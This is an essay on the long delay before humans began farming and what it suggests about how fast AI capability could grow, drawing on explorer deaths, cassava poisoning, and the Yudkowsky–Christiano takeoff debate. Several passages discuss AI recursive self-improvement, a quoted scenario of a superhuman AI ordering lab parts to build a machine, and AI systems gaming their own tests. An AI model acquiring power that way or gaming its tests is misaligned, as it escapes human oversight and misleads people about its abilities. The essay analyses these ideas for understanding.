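In 1860, Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior of Australia. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes how they and their companion John King ran out of food on the way back. They were stuck at Cooper's Creek because they could not carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest outpost. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, gave them cakes made from the seed pods of a fern called nardoo. When the explorers gathered nardoo themselves, they did not know how to prepare it safely, and it contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, but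 King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The same thing seems to have happened in the Arctic. Sir John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped their ships off King William Island, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, although Inuit had lived in the region for centuries.

Clever people can fail to work out such knowledge because the effects of a mistake may appear much later. Bitter cassava, a South American root, contains cyanide. Henrich told Patel that rinsing it a little improves the taste, so people may think it is safe, but the poison slowly builds up in their bodies. South Americans had developed a long process that removes the cyanide. When the plant reached Africa without the process, people ate it and fell ill. People may also use a technique successfully without fully understanding it. Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania could explain some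 of the mechanics of their bows, but not the importance of how the wood compresses.

The stranded explorers and their local neighbours had the same kind of brain and lived in the same place at the same time, so if intelligence were enough, the explorers should have managed about as well as the locals.

However, the two groups differed in much more than inherited knowledge. Local people had relatives, territory and a lifetime of practice, while the explorers had months to learn and were often starving. The BBC blames poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune as well as ignorance for the Australian disaster, and OpenEvo's *Lost explorers* includes disease among the causes of death in such cases. Franklin's 129 men would also have been a very large group to feed by hunting.

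Records of what the explorers did are sometimes poor too. *Going native in the north* (Cavell 2009) examines the common belief that Franklin's men died because British prejudice kept them from copying the Inuit. Nobody has found detailed records of the expedition, so there is no direct evidence of what its members thought or did. Most British writers in the early 1850s assumed that the men had adopted Inuit ways to survive.

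Henrich's cases are also all failures. Australian Book Review names John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory as explorers who had the leadership that Burke lacked. The stranded men brought their own culture, including guns, tinned food and European habits, some of which may have been worse than useless. Their deaths therefore don't show what a person with no inherited knowledge could do.

Henrich adds that camels that escaped from an expedition in Australia did well, and that many wild camels now live in the interior. The escaped camels could smell water a mile away and digest plants that would poison people. But Wills wrote at Cooper's Creek that his party's last two camels were dead, so instinct did not guarantee survival either.

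A better comparison is between the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and the British explorer Robert Scott, who set out for the South Pole at the same time. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) reports that Scott's men lived on biscuits and tinned meat, while Amundsen's ate fresh seal and penguin, as the Inuit had taught him. Amundsen reached the Pole without incident, and Scott's party died on the way back. The expeditions also differed in their transport and routes, but Amundsen credited what he had learned from the Inuit.

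Amundsen's success supports Henrich's claim that inherited knowledge matters, but it complicates the sceptics' use of that claim because it shows that knowledge can be copied much faster than it was discovered. People had needed many generations to build up the knowledge that the Inuit taught him. Amundsen, an able outsider, learned enough of it during a two-year survey of the Arctic to succeed in the Antarctic.

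*Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* stresses that humans depend not only on copying but also on "improvisational intelligence", the ability to produce new knowledge by exploring, experimenting and drawing inferences. The cases of stranded explorers show that this ability often works too slowly to save a starving man, but not how much it contributed over thousands of years to the knowledge that kept the Yandruwandha alive.

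### Constant causes and causes of change

Like Renfrew, Narayanan and Kapoor reason that brains that have hardly changed can't explain why people became so much more powerful. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't explain why humans gained this power and chimpanzees did not.

Suppose two boats are identical except that one has a small hole, which starts letting in a litre of water a minute at noon. Ten minutes later, that boat holds 10 litres and looks much like the other. If 600 litres are enough to sink it, it sinks at ten in the evening. The hole stayed the same size all day, so a change in the hole can't explain why the boat was afloat at noon but sank that night. But the hole does explain why this boat sank and the other did not.

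Intelligence could work in the same way, by affecting how fast a species adds to its power. People could then have the same brains for 60,000 years while their power kept growing. Human history would refute the theory only if intelligence were supposed to fix the amount of power a species has, because constant intelligence would then mean constant power. The theory also needs a feedback such as Kremer's, because adding power at a steady rate doesn't explain why human progress sped up.

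The boats show only that this is possible. Evidence that the human brain made such a difference comes from the other apes, which had just as much time. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) reports that chimpanzees have traditions and occasionally teach, but no evidence that they have developed tools with more than three parts.

Grace's thought experiment looks different with a chimpanzee added to it.

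| | Stone Age | America today |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Makes simple tools | Still makes only simple tools, even in a human home |
| Human | Alice: language, inherited skills, a hard life | Bob: more comfort and power than any Stone Age genius |

Grace is right that Bob owes almost all his advantage over Alice to society, but it doesn't follow that individual intelligence gives no power. A chimpanzee that grows up in Bob's house, with the same books and internet connection, gets almost none of his power. Society is the same for both, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the brain.

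Asking how much of a person's power comes from their brain and how much from their society may be a mistake, because each multiplies the effect of the other. Suppose that power equals intelligence times accumulated knowledge. Doubling intelligence from 1 unit to 2 then adds 1 unit of power for someone with 1 unit of knowledge, but 1,000 for someone with 1,000. The same improvement would have had little effect in the Stone Age and an enormous effect today. This formula is only an illustration, but the delay can't rule it out, since it shows only how much power intelligence gave people when they had little knowledge to combine it with.

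The comparison with chimpanzees also does not show which mental ability matters. Vinding lists language, a strong tendency to learn from others and cooperation as the main differences between individual humans and chimpanzees. Henrich points out that Neanderthals had larger brains than the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them, and suspects that the newcomers may have been worse at solving problems alone. Brain size is a poor guide to ability, so this is a weak argument about any particular group. But if the crucial human ability was learning from others, a machine that was better only at reasoning alone would not have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over apes.

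### What follows for AI

Sceptics draw several conclusions from the human record, and the delay doesn't support them equally well.

The delay supports a limited form of the claim that individual intelligence gives little power. The many generations that lived before farming are good evidence that a human brain gives its owner little power over the world without much inherited knowledge. The delay can't show that intelligence is weak in someone who already has that knowledge. It also can't show that an intelligence far above the human range would be equally limited, because no human has had one.

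A second claim is that human power depends mainly on collective intelligence. The delay is compatible with this claim but doesn't establish it, because climate could explain most of a delay that began 50,000 to 100,000 years ago. The claim needs support from the separate evidence about population, contact and lost skills, which is stronger for farmers than for foragers. Collective intelligence also depends on individual minds. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives individual intelligence a key role in inventing things, teaching and choosing whom to copy.

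The claim that superhuman AI would gain power slowly needs the most additional premises. Grace's argument is about a few AI systems that are only somewhat better than people. Suppose the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 years of individual work. An AI that did the work of ten people would need 30,000 years to do it alone. A million copies of an AI that each did the work of one person would need less than four months if the work divided perfectly. Real projects don't divide perfectly, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time, but the forecast still depends on the number of copies.

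Grace accepts this. She writes that greater intelligence won't produce achievements like a society's unless the AI is itself on the scale of a society. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, though people might restrict what the systems could do with it. Mainly, she thinks AI systems near human level probably won't destroy the world immediately and will find it harder to amass power than many people imagine.

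Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. New technologies spread slowly because people must develop uses for them, try them out and adjust. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and they think it would for AI too, however quickly the underlying methods improved. Their argument doesn't depend on how long humans took to start farming. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that they conclude too easily from gradual effects that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Human population growth, for example, looked gradual for most of its history.

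Vinding thinks that what we know about economic growth makes a sudden takeoff by one AI system unlikely, because human abilities grew through exchange between many people and tools. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a single isolated machine could outgrow the rest of the world. It is a weaker objection to rapid growth across an economy full of AI systems, which could also exchange ideas and build on one another's work.

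### Is general intelligence an evolutionary advantage at all?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a good survival strategy, and that we value it highly because we happen to have it. A cheetah that could think about evolution might value speed for the same reason. Klotz proposes measuring success by how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

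This comparison is unfair because it sets a lineage of many species against one species. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years. It would be fairer to compare the horseshoe crab lineage with mammals, which have existed for over 200 million years, and *Homo sapiens* with other individual mammal species. Those typically last about a million years, so humans are still young. Klotz acknowledges that 300,000 years is too short to judge, and that looking at lineages alive today leaves out all the simple ones that died out.

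Klotz also examines mass extinctions. Small bodies, varied diets and burrows helped animals survive the asteroid impact that killed most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and studies of the survivors don't list intelligence among the reasons they survived. But no animal then had anything like human intelligence, so the extinction doesn't show whether it would have helped. Klotz concedes that a more intelligent species might be able to deflect an asteroid.

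Another of his findings, from a 2016 study, is that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies and few young. Slow breeding also made the largest animals vulnerable to Pleistocene hunters. The finding may be weaker evidence against the power of intelligence than it first seems, because people endanger many of today's threatened mammals. The study may partly show how poorly large-brained animals fare alongside humans.

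Klotz's most important argument, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that uses it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Only humans have knowingly built the means to destroy themselves, but it is doubtful that only intelligence creates such threats. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz praises for their persistence, filled the air with oxygen, and this may have poisoned much of the life around them and helped to freeze the planet.

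Klotz uses the paradox as an argument for caution about AI, and it is one, but it doesn't support the view that intelligence brings little power. He accepts that humans dominate the planet and that intelligence gives them extraordinary power. He notes that people took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons, and he suggests that any intelligent species might follow the same course. One case can't establish that pattern, but if the pattern were real, a long delay would be a poor reason to expect an intelligent species to remain harmless.

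## How do people who expect steep returns to intelligence explain the delay?

People who expect steep returns to intelligence give three main explanations for the delay: it was short by evolutionary standards, humans were only just intelligent enough to start a civilisation, and they couldn't use their growing knowledge to build better brains. Each explanation makes the delay weaker evidence against steep returns, but none shows that returns are steep. The argument for steep returns still depends on comparing humans with other apes, and Paul Christiano and others interpret that comparison differently.

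### The choice of clock

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI could gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and he expects the gains to be very large. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued online about AI takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI of far greater ability. Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it, which would give people some time to react.

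Yudkowsky replied that humans had also gone through a mediocre stage, taking about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to being barely able to build AI. But that is "an eyeblink in evolutionary time", so he thought the same stage might last a month in AI, or possibly an hour.

By the same reasoning, the delay looks short. Yudkowsky dates the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, to about 200 billion days (nearly 550 million years) ago. If that history were compressed into one year, the people of Jebel Irhoud would appear less than five hours before midnight on 31 December. Farming would begin eleven and a half minutes before midnight, and industry 14 seconds before.

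This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the rise of humans was gradual by the standards of other animals. It is a poor answer to the question of why people with modern brains took so many lifetimes to start farming, because natural selection works at a different speed from invention. Yudkowsky gives a standard formula for the number of generations that a useful mutation needs to spread through a whole population:

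generations = 2 × ln(N) / s

Here *N* is the population size and *s* is the mutation's advantage in survival and reproduction. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread, or 19,200 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Only 15 such mutations could spread one after another in the 288,000 years between Jebel Irhoud and the first farms, although many could spread at the same time. The delay of 11,520 generations was therefore fairly short for natural selection but very long for learning, since a person can learn to make a fishing net in far less than a generation.

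Yudkowsky's earlier work suggests a better way to measure time for AI, which is to count steps of thought. He treats time as a resource that allows events to happen in sequence, as when the discovery of electricity had to come before the invention of the transistor. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he argues that physics would allow minds to think a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind could do a year's worth of human thinking in 31 seconds, and could do as much as a person would in the time between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death in under 21 hours.

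The table shows how long the delay before farming would last on different timescales. The third row assumes that AI research has lasted 70 years and that those 70 years correspond to the whole history of animals.

| Clock | Length of the delay before farming |
|---|---|
| Calendar time | 288,000 years |
| Thinking a million times as fast as a human | 105 days |
| Animal evolution, scaled to the history of AI research | 13 days |

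The 13-day figure is just a proportion, and no known mechanism connects the pace of animal evolution to the pace of AI research. The 105-day figure would be reasonable if slow thinking had caused the delay, but not if people were waiting for a steadier climate, because thinking faster would not have ended the ice age any sooner.

Christiano prefers to measure AI against the researchers who are building it. He estimates that when AI systems contribute about as much to progress as human researchers do, their contribution will take about a year to double. If AI made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If doubling times kept halving, all the doublings together would take 24 months, so Christiano also expects growth to become explosive. He objects only to the idea that a new process starts out far faster than the one it overtakes,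 which he compares to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast from the beginning.

Yudkowsky asked when human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Nobody can give a date, but the archaeological record fits Christiano's view fairly well. New techniques at first appeared about as slowly as biological change, and culture then sped up. If culture had been much faster than evolution from the start, the long delay would not have happened.

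### Only just intelligent enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" in an online question-and-answer session (*Science AMA series*, 2014). He added that humans filled this role because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it. He makes the same claim in his book *Superintelligence*.

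He reasons that evolution usually raises intelligence slowly, while a civilisation grows quickly once it has started. The first species intelligent enough to build a civilisation will therefore do so before it has evolved to be much more intelligent than necessary. A species that can only just do something will probably be slow to do it, so we should expect a delay.

Henrich designed his model of lost skills for a different purpose, but it shows how a species just above a threshold could progress very slowly. α is the loss in copying a skill, and β is the variation between copiers. With 1,000 learners and β set to 1, skill improves only if α is below about 7.49. If α is 7.4, skill rises by 0.085 units per generation. If people learn slightly better, so that α is 6.5, it rises by 0.985 units, nearly 12 times as fast.

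The origin of farming is the obvious problem for Bostrom's claim. In an online exchange about the claim, a critic argued that the peoples who took up farming independently are very unlikely to have all become intelligent enough at the same time. A change in climate explains the timing better, and it implies that people were capable of farming long before they started.

A defender of the claim replied that the last ice age lasted only from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, whereas humans took millions of years to evolve from apes. The ice age could have held people back only at the very end of that process. The two then disagreed about why nobody had farmed before the ice age. If people had long been intelligent enough, they should have started farming in the previous warm period. The defender could take the fact that they didn't as a sign that they were still slightly below the threshold.

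That inference is weak, because a lack of knowledge or chance could also explain why nobody farmed then. Recent natural selection doesn't support it either, because the rise that Akbari and colleagues found in genetic scores for test results came mostly after farming began.

But Bostrom's claim could be true even if people were capable of farming long before they started. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 7 million years ago, so even a delay of 300,000 years is only about 4 per cent of the time since then. If intelligence rose at a steady rate, people who had been capable of farming since the time of the Jebel Irhoud fossils would have ended up only slightly above the minimum needed. Bostrom is probably right if "stupidest possible" allows a margin of that size. The delay would then need another explanation, because people would already have been intelligent enough to farm.

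His claim also doesn't establish how much more power a species well above the threshold would have, because returns can be steep at a threshold and much flatter above it. In the example from Henrich's model, reducing α from 7.4 to 6.5 makes progress nearly 12 times as fast, but reducing it by the same amount again, to 5.6, only about doubles the speed.

### Brains that could not improve

Yudkowsky's strongest argument is that human technology advanced enormously even though people could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how they learned. Farming, writing and science helped people make further progress, but only with the brains they already had. An AI could use its advances to get more and faster hardware and better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its abilities to grow much faster than human technology did.

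He illustrates the argument with computer chips. Suppose human researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If those researchers were themselves programs running on the chips, the second doubling would take 9 months and the third 4.5. All the doublings together would take 36 months, after which the speed would in theory be infinite.

The equation behind this has the same form as Kremer's equation for population. Let *S* be the speed of the chips and *r* the rate at which human researchers improve them. With humans doing the work, *S* grows at the rate *rS*. If the researchers run on the chips, they also think *S* times as fast:

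dS/dt = rS × S = rS²

With an 18-month doubling time, *r* is ln 2/18 per month. If the researchers speed up continuously instead of in steps, *S* becomes infinite after 1/*r*, or about 26 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these figures, because physical limits would intervene and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He uses the example to show that progress should speed up when the researchers benefit from their own results.

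The argument depends on human brains having stayed the same. Yudkowsky knew of claims that human evolution had sped up since farming began, and of Gregory Clark's theory that the Industrial Revolution may have come about partly because conscientious British merchants had more children. He considers any such changes tiny compared with the basic design of the brain. That seems reasonable, given how little genes are known to have changed people's abilities in that time.

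The assumption that humans couldn't use their gains to add more brainpower is more doubtful. No individual could get a bigger brain, but the species grew from perhaps 1 million people to more than 8 billion. If Kremer is right, the acceleration came from this growth in population. In that case, human history already includes a roughly 8,000-fold increase in total brainpower, and an AI would need some further advantage to do better than people did.

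Yudkowsky answers that better minds are worth more than additional minds. No number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large group of opponents playing together as "The World". He also thinks that ten people working for ten years usually achieve more than a hundred people working for one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. These examples make it plausible that the quality of minds matters more than their number for some problems. But if Henrich is right, the number of people who can learn from one another also matters a great deal.

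The argument also works only if minds can be improved without each improvement being much harder than the last. Yudkowsky cites the fossil record as evidence for this. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than an ape's, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million years to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in the brain had been ten times as hard as the one before, he would expect the later stage to have taken much longer.

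He admits that this depends on which fossils one picks as markers, and that natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in the later stage. He adds that a mutation must give a reasonable advantage to have much chance of spreading, so improvements to the brain must have brought more than a tiny benefit. The human brain also uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so larger brains are very unlikely to have evolved unless they were useful.

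This evidence comes from before the delay, and brain size had stopped growing by about the time of Jebel Irhoud. Yudkowsky acknowledges that recent human evolution did not strongly select for larger brains, since some Neanderthals may have had larger ones. Difficult births may have limited head size, but he doubts the limit was absolute, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive the birth. The benefits of greater intelligence, measured in surviving children, may have levelled off.

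That is awkward for his argument but doesn't refute it, because having more children is different from having more power over the world. Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann had only one child. A foraging band may have had little use for someone like von Neumann, and that person's genes would have spread no faster than anyone else's, even if such people could have done a great deal in a society with laboratories.

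Robin Hanson distrusts arguments like this one because he thinks it is too easy to invent new abstractions about distant events. He prefers to rely on measured trends and ideas that have already worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky replies by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment had changed when government policy changed. A trend can stop when its causes change, so one that human researchers produced may not continue once machines do the research.

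This is a good reason not to apply the length of the delay directly to AI. It also weakens Yudkowsky's estimate of a month or an hour, which applies a proportion from biological evolution to a very different process. He complains that people who rely on past trends each choose a different trend, but the same objection applies to the choice of a clock.

Yudkowsky thought that without better minds of any kind, technology might change the world only about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it had between 1900 and 2000. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Kremer's accelerating growth having continued. But if growth with fixed brains was unimpressive, human history provides less support for explosive growth with improving ones, and his argument depends more on his claims about evolution and computer science.

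### What natural selection was favouring

Christiano accepts that humans quickly became far more capable than chimpanzees, but attributes this to a change in what natural selection was favouring. *Changing selection pressures argument* traces this reading to a blog post he wrote in 2018. Chimpanzees do not survive by doing science or adding to a store of knowledge, so natural selection did little to make them good at these things. There may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at both, but there was no selection pressure for those changes.

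The benefits were also hard for natural selection to act on, because knowledge that lasts for generations is enormously useful to a group but brings little personal gain to someone who passes it on. Nor can evolution favour a skill for benefits that will only appear in a thousand generations. Once circumstances changed and culture began to help individuals, their descendants quickly got better at it. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

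His argument was about the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but it also makes the delay less puzzling. People's brains had evolved to help them live as foragers, not to plant wheat or build cities, so it would be unsurprising if they took a long time to find these uses for their abilities.

Yudkowsky agrees that humans did not evolve to be engineers. He thinks this makes it more impressive that brains evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people are general enough to design nuclear power stations. Since humans differ from chimpanzees by relatively few genes, he infers that a small change to a mind can add many abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on a similar change. He also argues that having most of a technology does not guarantee most of its effects. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10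 per cent of human influence on the environment.

The delay complicates that comparison, because early *Homo sapiens* had nearly all of the modern brain but far less than 10 per cent of today's influence. Yudkowsky explains this by saying people had to add inventions such as writing and science, which could come much faster than evolutionary changes because they needed no new genes. That is plausible, but it means the change in the brain gave people most of their power only once those inventions arrived.

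The disagreement depends partly on how easily other animals could have developed culture. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) considers three reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why chimpanzees lack advanced culture | Probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
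| Culture is not very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Abilities could rise abruptly |
| Culture would be useful, but natural selection does not favour it directly | 45% | Developers might avoid the jump by aiming for useful abilities earlier |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Abilities could rise abruptly once other skills are in place |

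The first explanation has some simple mathematics behind it. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected length of the chain of people who have it is:

L = 1/(1 − p)

The chain is 10 people long at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A small improvement in copying therefore lengthens the chain more when accuracy is already high. Like Henrich's model, this could help explain a long delay.

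The second explanation is closest to Christiano's. Language needs a speaker and a listener, so the first animal to speak would gain nothing. Listeners also need a reason to believe what they hear. However, Ngo points out that many animals have overcome similar obstacles to altruism, often by starting with close relatives. He still gives this explanation the highest probability because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills if people bred them for it for a few thousand years.

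A comment on Ngo's essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that such changes must have existed, since humans evolved from apes somehow. The implication for AI depends on whether human developers would also miss simple changes. Ngo thinks they could, and gives only a 30 per cent probability that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and someone who had never seen cultural learning would probably not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

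Developers are also less in control than Christiano's argument suggests. They choose the training method and the data, but the training process sets the network's details, which nobody fully understands. So they may train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and get abilities they didn't plan, much as happened in evolution. But people can make up for an AI's missing skills by doing those parts of a job themselves, so an incomplete AI can be useful in a way that an incomplete animal can't. This makes a smooth rise in usefulness more likely.

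Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. He also stressed that the dispute is narrower than it looks, because even Christiano's gradual takeoff would be much faster than most people expect.

### A new way to pass on knowledge

In 2023, Quintin Pope attributed the jump in human capabilities to how knowledge passes between generations. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes survive, and natural selection changes those slowly. Human culture lets each generation keep some of what the last one learned, so progress no longer depends on genetic change.

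He supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain updates what it has learned twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Culture made use of a large amount of learning that had previously been lost.

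Pope argues that AI development has no such reserve. Developers already put most of their computing power into training large models, and they don't train billions of small ones and then delete what each has learned. On this view, AI can still improve quickly, but it probably won't repeat this particular jump.

The delay is a problem for Pope's numbers. If culture had really advanced 100,000 times as fast as evolution since Jebel Irhoud, the 288,000 years before farming would have been equivalent to 28.8 billion years of evolution, more than 50 times the whole history of animals. Probably far less knowledge survived from one generation to the next than that rate implies, and most of what people learned added nothing new. Children spend much of their lives learning what their parents already knew, and small groups can lose what they have learned. Pope's mechanism may still be right, but the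 ability to pass on knowledge was evidently not enough to bring rapid progress, since people had probably been building on inherited techniques for 300,000 years before Jebel Irhoud.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* raises a different objection. Human children today are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but this ability could have evolved after cultural growth began, as people came to depend on culture. The essay compares this with dogs: chihuahuas are far more loyal and harmless than wolves, but that doesn't show that their wild ancestors were already unusually loyal and harmless. If nobody knows what set off cultural growth in humans, it is harder to rule out something similar in AI.

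Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had considered a version of Pope's conclusion: the ability to accumulate knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once, so that most of the human advantage over chimpanzees can't be repeated. In his example, a thousand individuals who share 1 per cent of their knowledge outdo 100 million who share none, but a thousand who share everything can't outdo 100 million who share 1 per cent. Going from no sharing to a little would then matter far more than all later increases.

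He doubts that humans have already had most of the benefit. People can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make thousands of copies of Einstein, but AI systems might be able to do both. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although it came long after people could share knowledge. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that all the important thresholds are in the past, but it doesn't establish that the next one would bring gains as large as those separating humans from chimpanzees.

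Pope thinks that a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, or if they seek out the data they need to learn new skills. People have never been able to redesign their own brains, so he would judge how fast a takeoff might be from experience with AI systems and give no weight to how suddenly humans pulled ahead of other apes.

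## Does slow human trial and error mean that AI must also learn slowly?

Slow human trial and error gives only limited reason to expect AI to learn slowly. Prehistoric people had to wait for some results, but they lost more time because they couldn't tell what the results meant. When learning is limited by how fast results arrive, researchers call this an experimentation bottleneck. AI faces one wherever results come slowly and nobody has found a quicker test.

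### Why able people learned slowly

Bitter cassava shows how hard it can be to learn from experience. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces Henrich's account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare it. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid into a drink, leave the fibre and starch for two more days and then bake them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. Simply boiling the roots would be quicker and prevent the bitter taste and immediate sickness, but years or decades later the cook's family might develop swollen necks or paralysed legs.

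Henrich calls such a recipe causally opaque, because the people who follow it can't easily infer what each step does. Because the recipe works, children who learn it have rarely seen anyone poisoned.

Small groups also make it hard to learn from illness. Konzo is a sudden, permanent paralysis of the legs that researchers link to badly processed cassava. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that it usually affects 1 to 5 per cent of people in affected areas. Suppose one cassava recipe paralyses 4 per cent of those who use it and a better one paralyses 2 per cent. If two bands of 50 people each used a different recipe, we would expect two cases in the first band and one in the second. But about four times in ten, the band with the better recipe would have at least as many cases as the other by chance. A modern researcher would need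 more than 1,100 people on each recipe for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

Some of the harm is invisible. According to *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, children in affected areas do worse on tests of thinking even if they don't have konzo.

Experimenting was also risky. Henrich told Patel that once a technique is good, changing it almost always makes it worse. He thinks many new techniques began as copying mistakes, and that useful ones spread because people imitate healthy and successful families. A technique with a large benefit can spread quickly this way, but one with a small benefit might take 1,000 years, or 40 generations.

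Making the same design for years doesn't necessarily teach people why it works either. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania, aged 15 to 77. The researchers asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. Older men knew no more about these effects than younger ones, although boys start making bows as young as three. Henrich told Patel that the bow-makers had never tried other woods, so they couldn't say how a different wood would perform.

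The interviews can't show how much the bow's inventors understood. Jacob Harris, who led the study, thinks both blind copying and causal knowledge matter.

The benefits of processing cassava may also be easier to notice than Henrich suggests. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on, whether the two-day rest affects the bread. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, which Tukanoans like. The hardest steps remove the bitterness, so the cook notices their benefit at the next meal. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it. But if they are right, taste let cooks quickly test for a slow-acting poison without knowing they were doing so.

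### Testing a slow poison in a week

A study in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows how much faster people can learn with the right test. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling studied a region where women soaked cassava for several nights until a new highway opened in 1975. Traders then began buying dried roots in bulk, and women often cut the soaking to one or two nights to sell more. The researchers linked these shortcuts to the disease konzo. They found no reports of it in a neighbouring region where women always soaked roots for at least four nights.

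Ignorance and poverty both contributed to the problem. The women knew that eating roots soaked too briefly could cause dizziness and vomiting within hours, but they needed the money.

In 1990, the researchers asked two women to prepare 100 bitter roots using three shortcuts. They then measured the cyanide-releasing compounds in the flour.

| Shortcut | Soaking | Cyanide equivalent (mg per kg of flour) |
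|---|---|---|
| Whole roots, dried for four days | One night | 115 |
| Small pounded pieces, dried for one day | One night | 26 |
| Small pounded pieces, dried for one day | Two nights | 185 |

The level considered safe was 10 milligrams. Pounded pieces soaked for two nights contained seven times as much poison as those soaked for one, the opposite of what a sensible cook would have guessed. The pieces soaked longer were softer and dried faster, and the main poison stops breaking down once the flour is dry.

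The village part of the experiment took less than a week because the researchers could measure the poison directly and didn't have to wait for anyone to fall ill. Knowing the cause also made prevention quicker. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* reports that a simple method of wetting the flour has prevented konzo in 13 villages with nearly 10,000 people, and that a programme takes about nine months.

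### The case that any mind must wait

In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticises the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thinking about it. He quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has the parts for a tiny machine two days later.

Kelly objects that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cleverer researcher can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Computer simulations run faster, but researchers must check them against real cells. Kelly does expect AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and his argument against instant results leaves room for very fast progress.

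*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends the argument from experiments to skills. Reed thinks that AI systems get good at what they practise, but that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most kinds of work. The internet is full of writing about running a company or winning an election, but it contains few step-by-step records of people doing these things. He compares training on such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

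Learning more from each example would not solve this problem if there were no relevant examples. Reed doubts that simulations could supply them, because some of the information doesn't exist until customers or voters make their choices. He concludes that AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would get better at their own tests without getting much better at real work. He notes that on one well-known programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

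A cook who judges cassava only by its bitterness makes the same mistake, because she can remove the bitter taste and still poison her family.

Reed is persuasive about skills that depend on how people react, such as selling or campaigning, but less persuasive that learning them must take a long time. An AI company could put many copies of a system to work in different businesses at once and train the next version on all their results. Reed himself thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years, which is only two human generations.

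### The shopping trip

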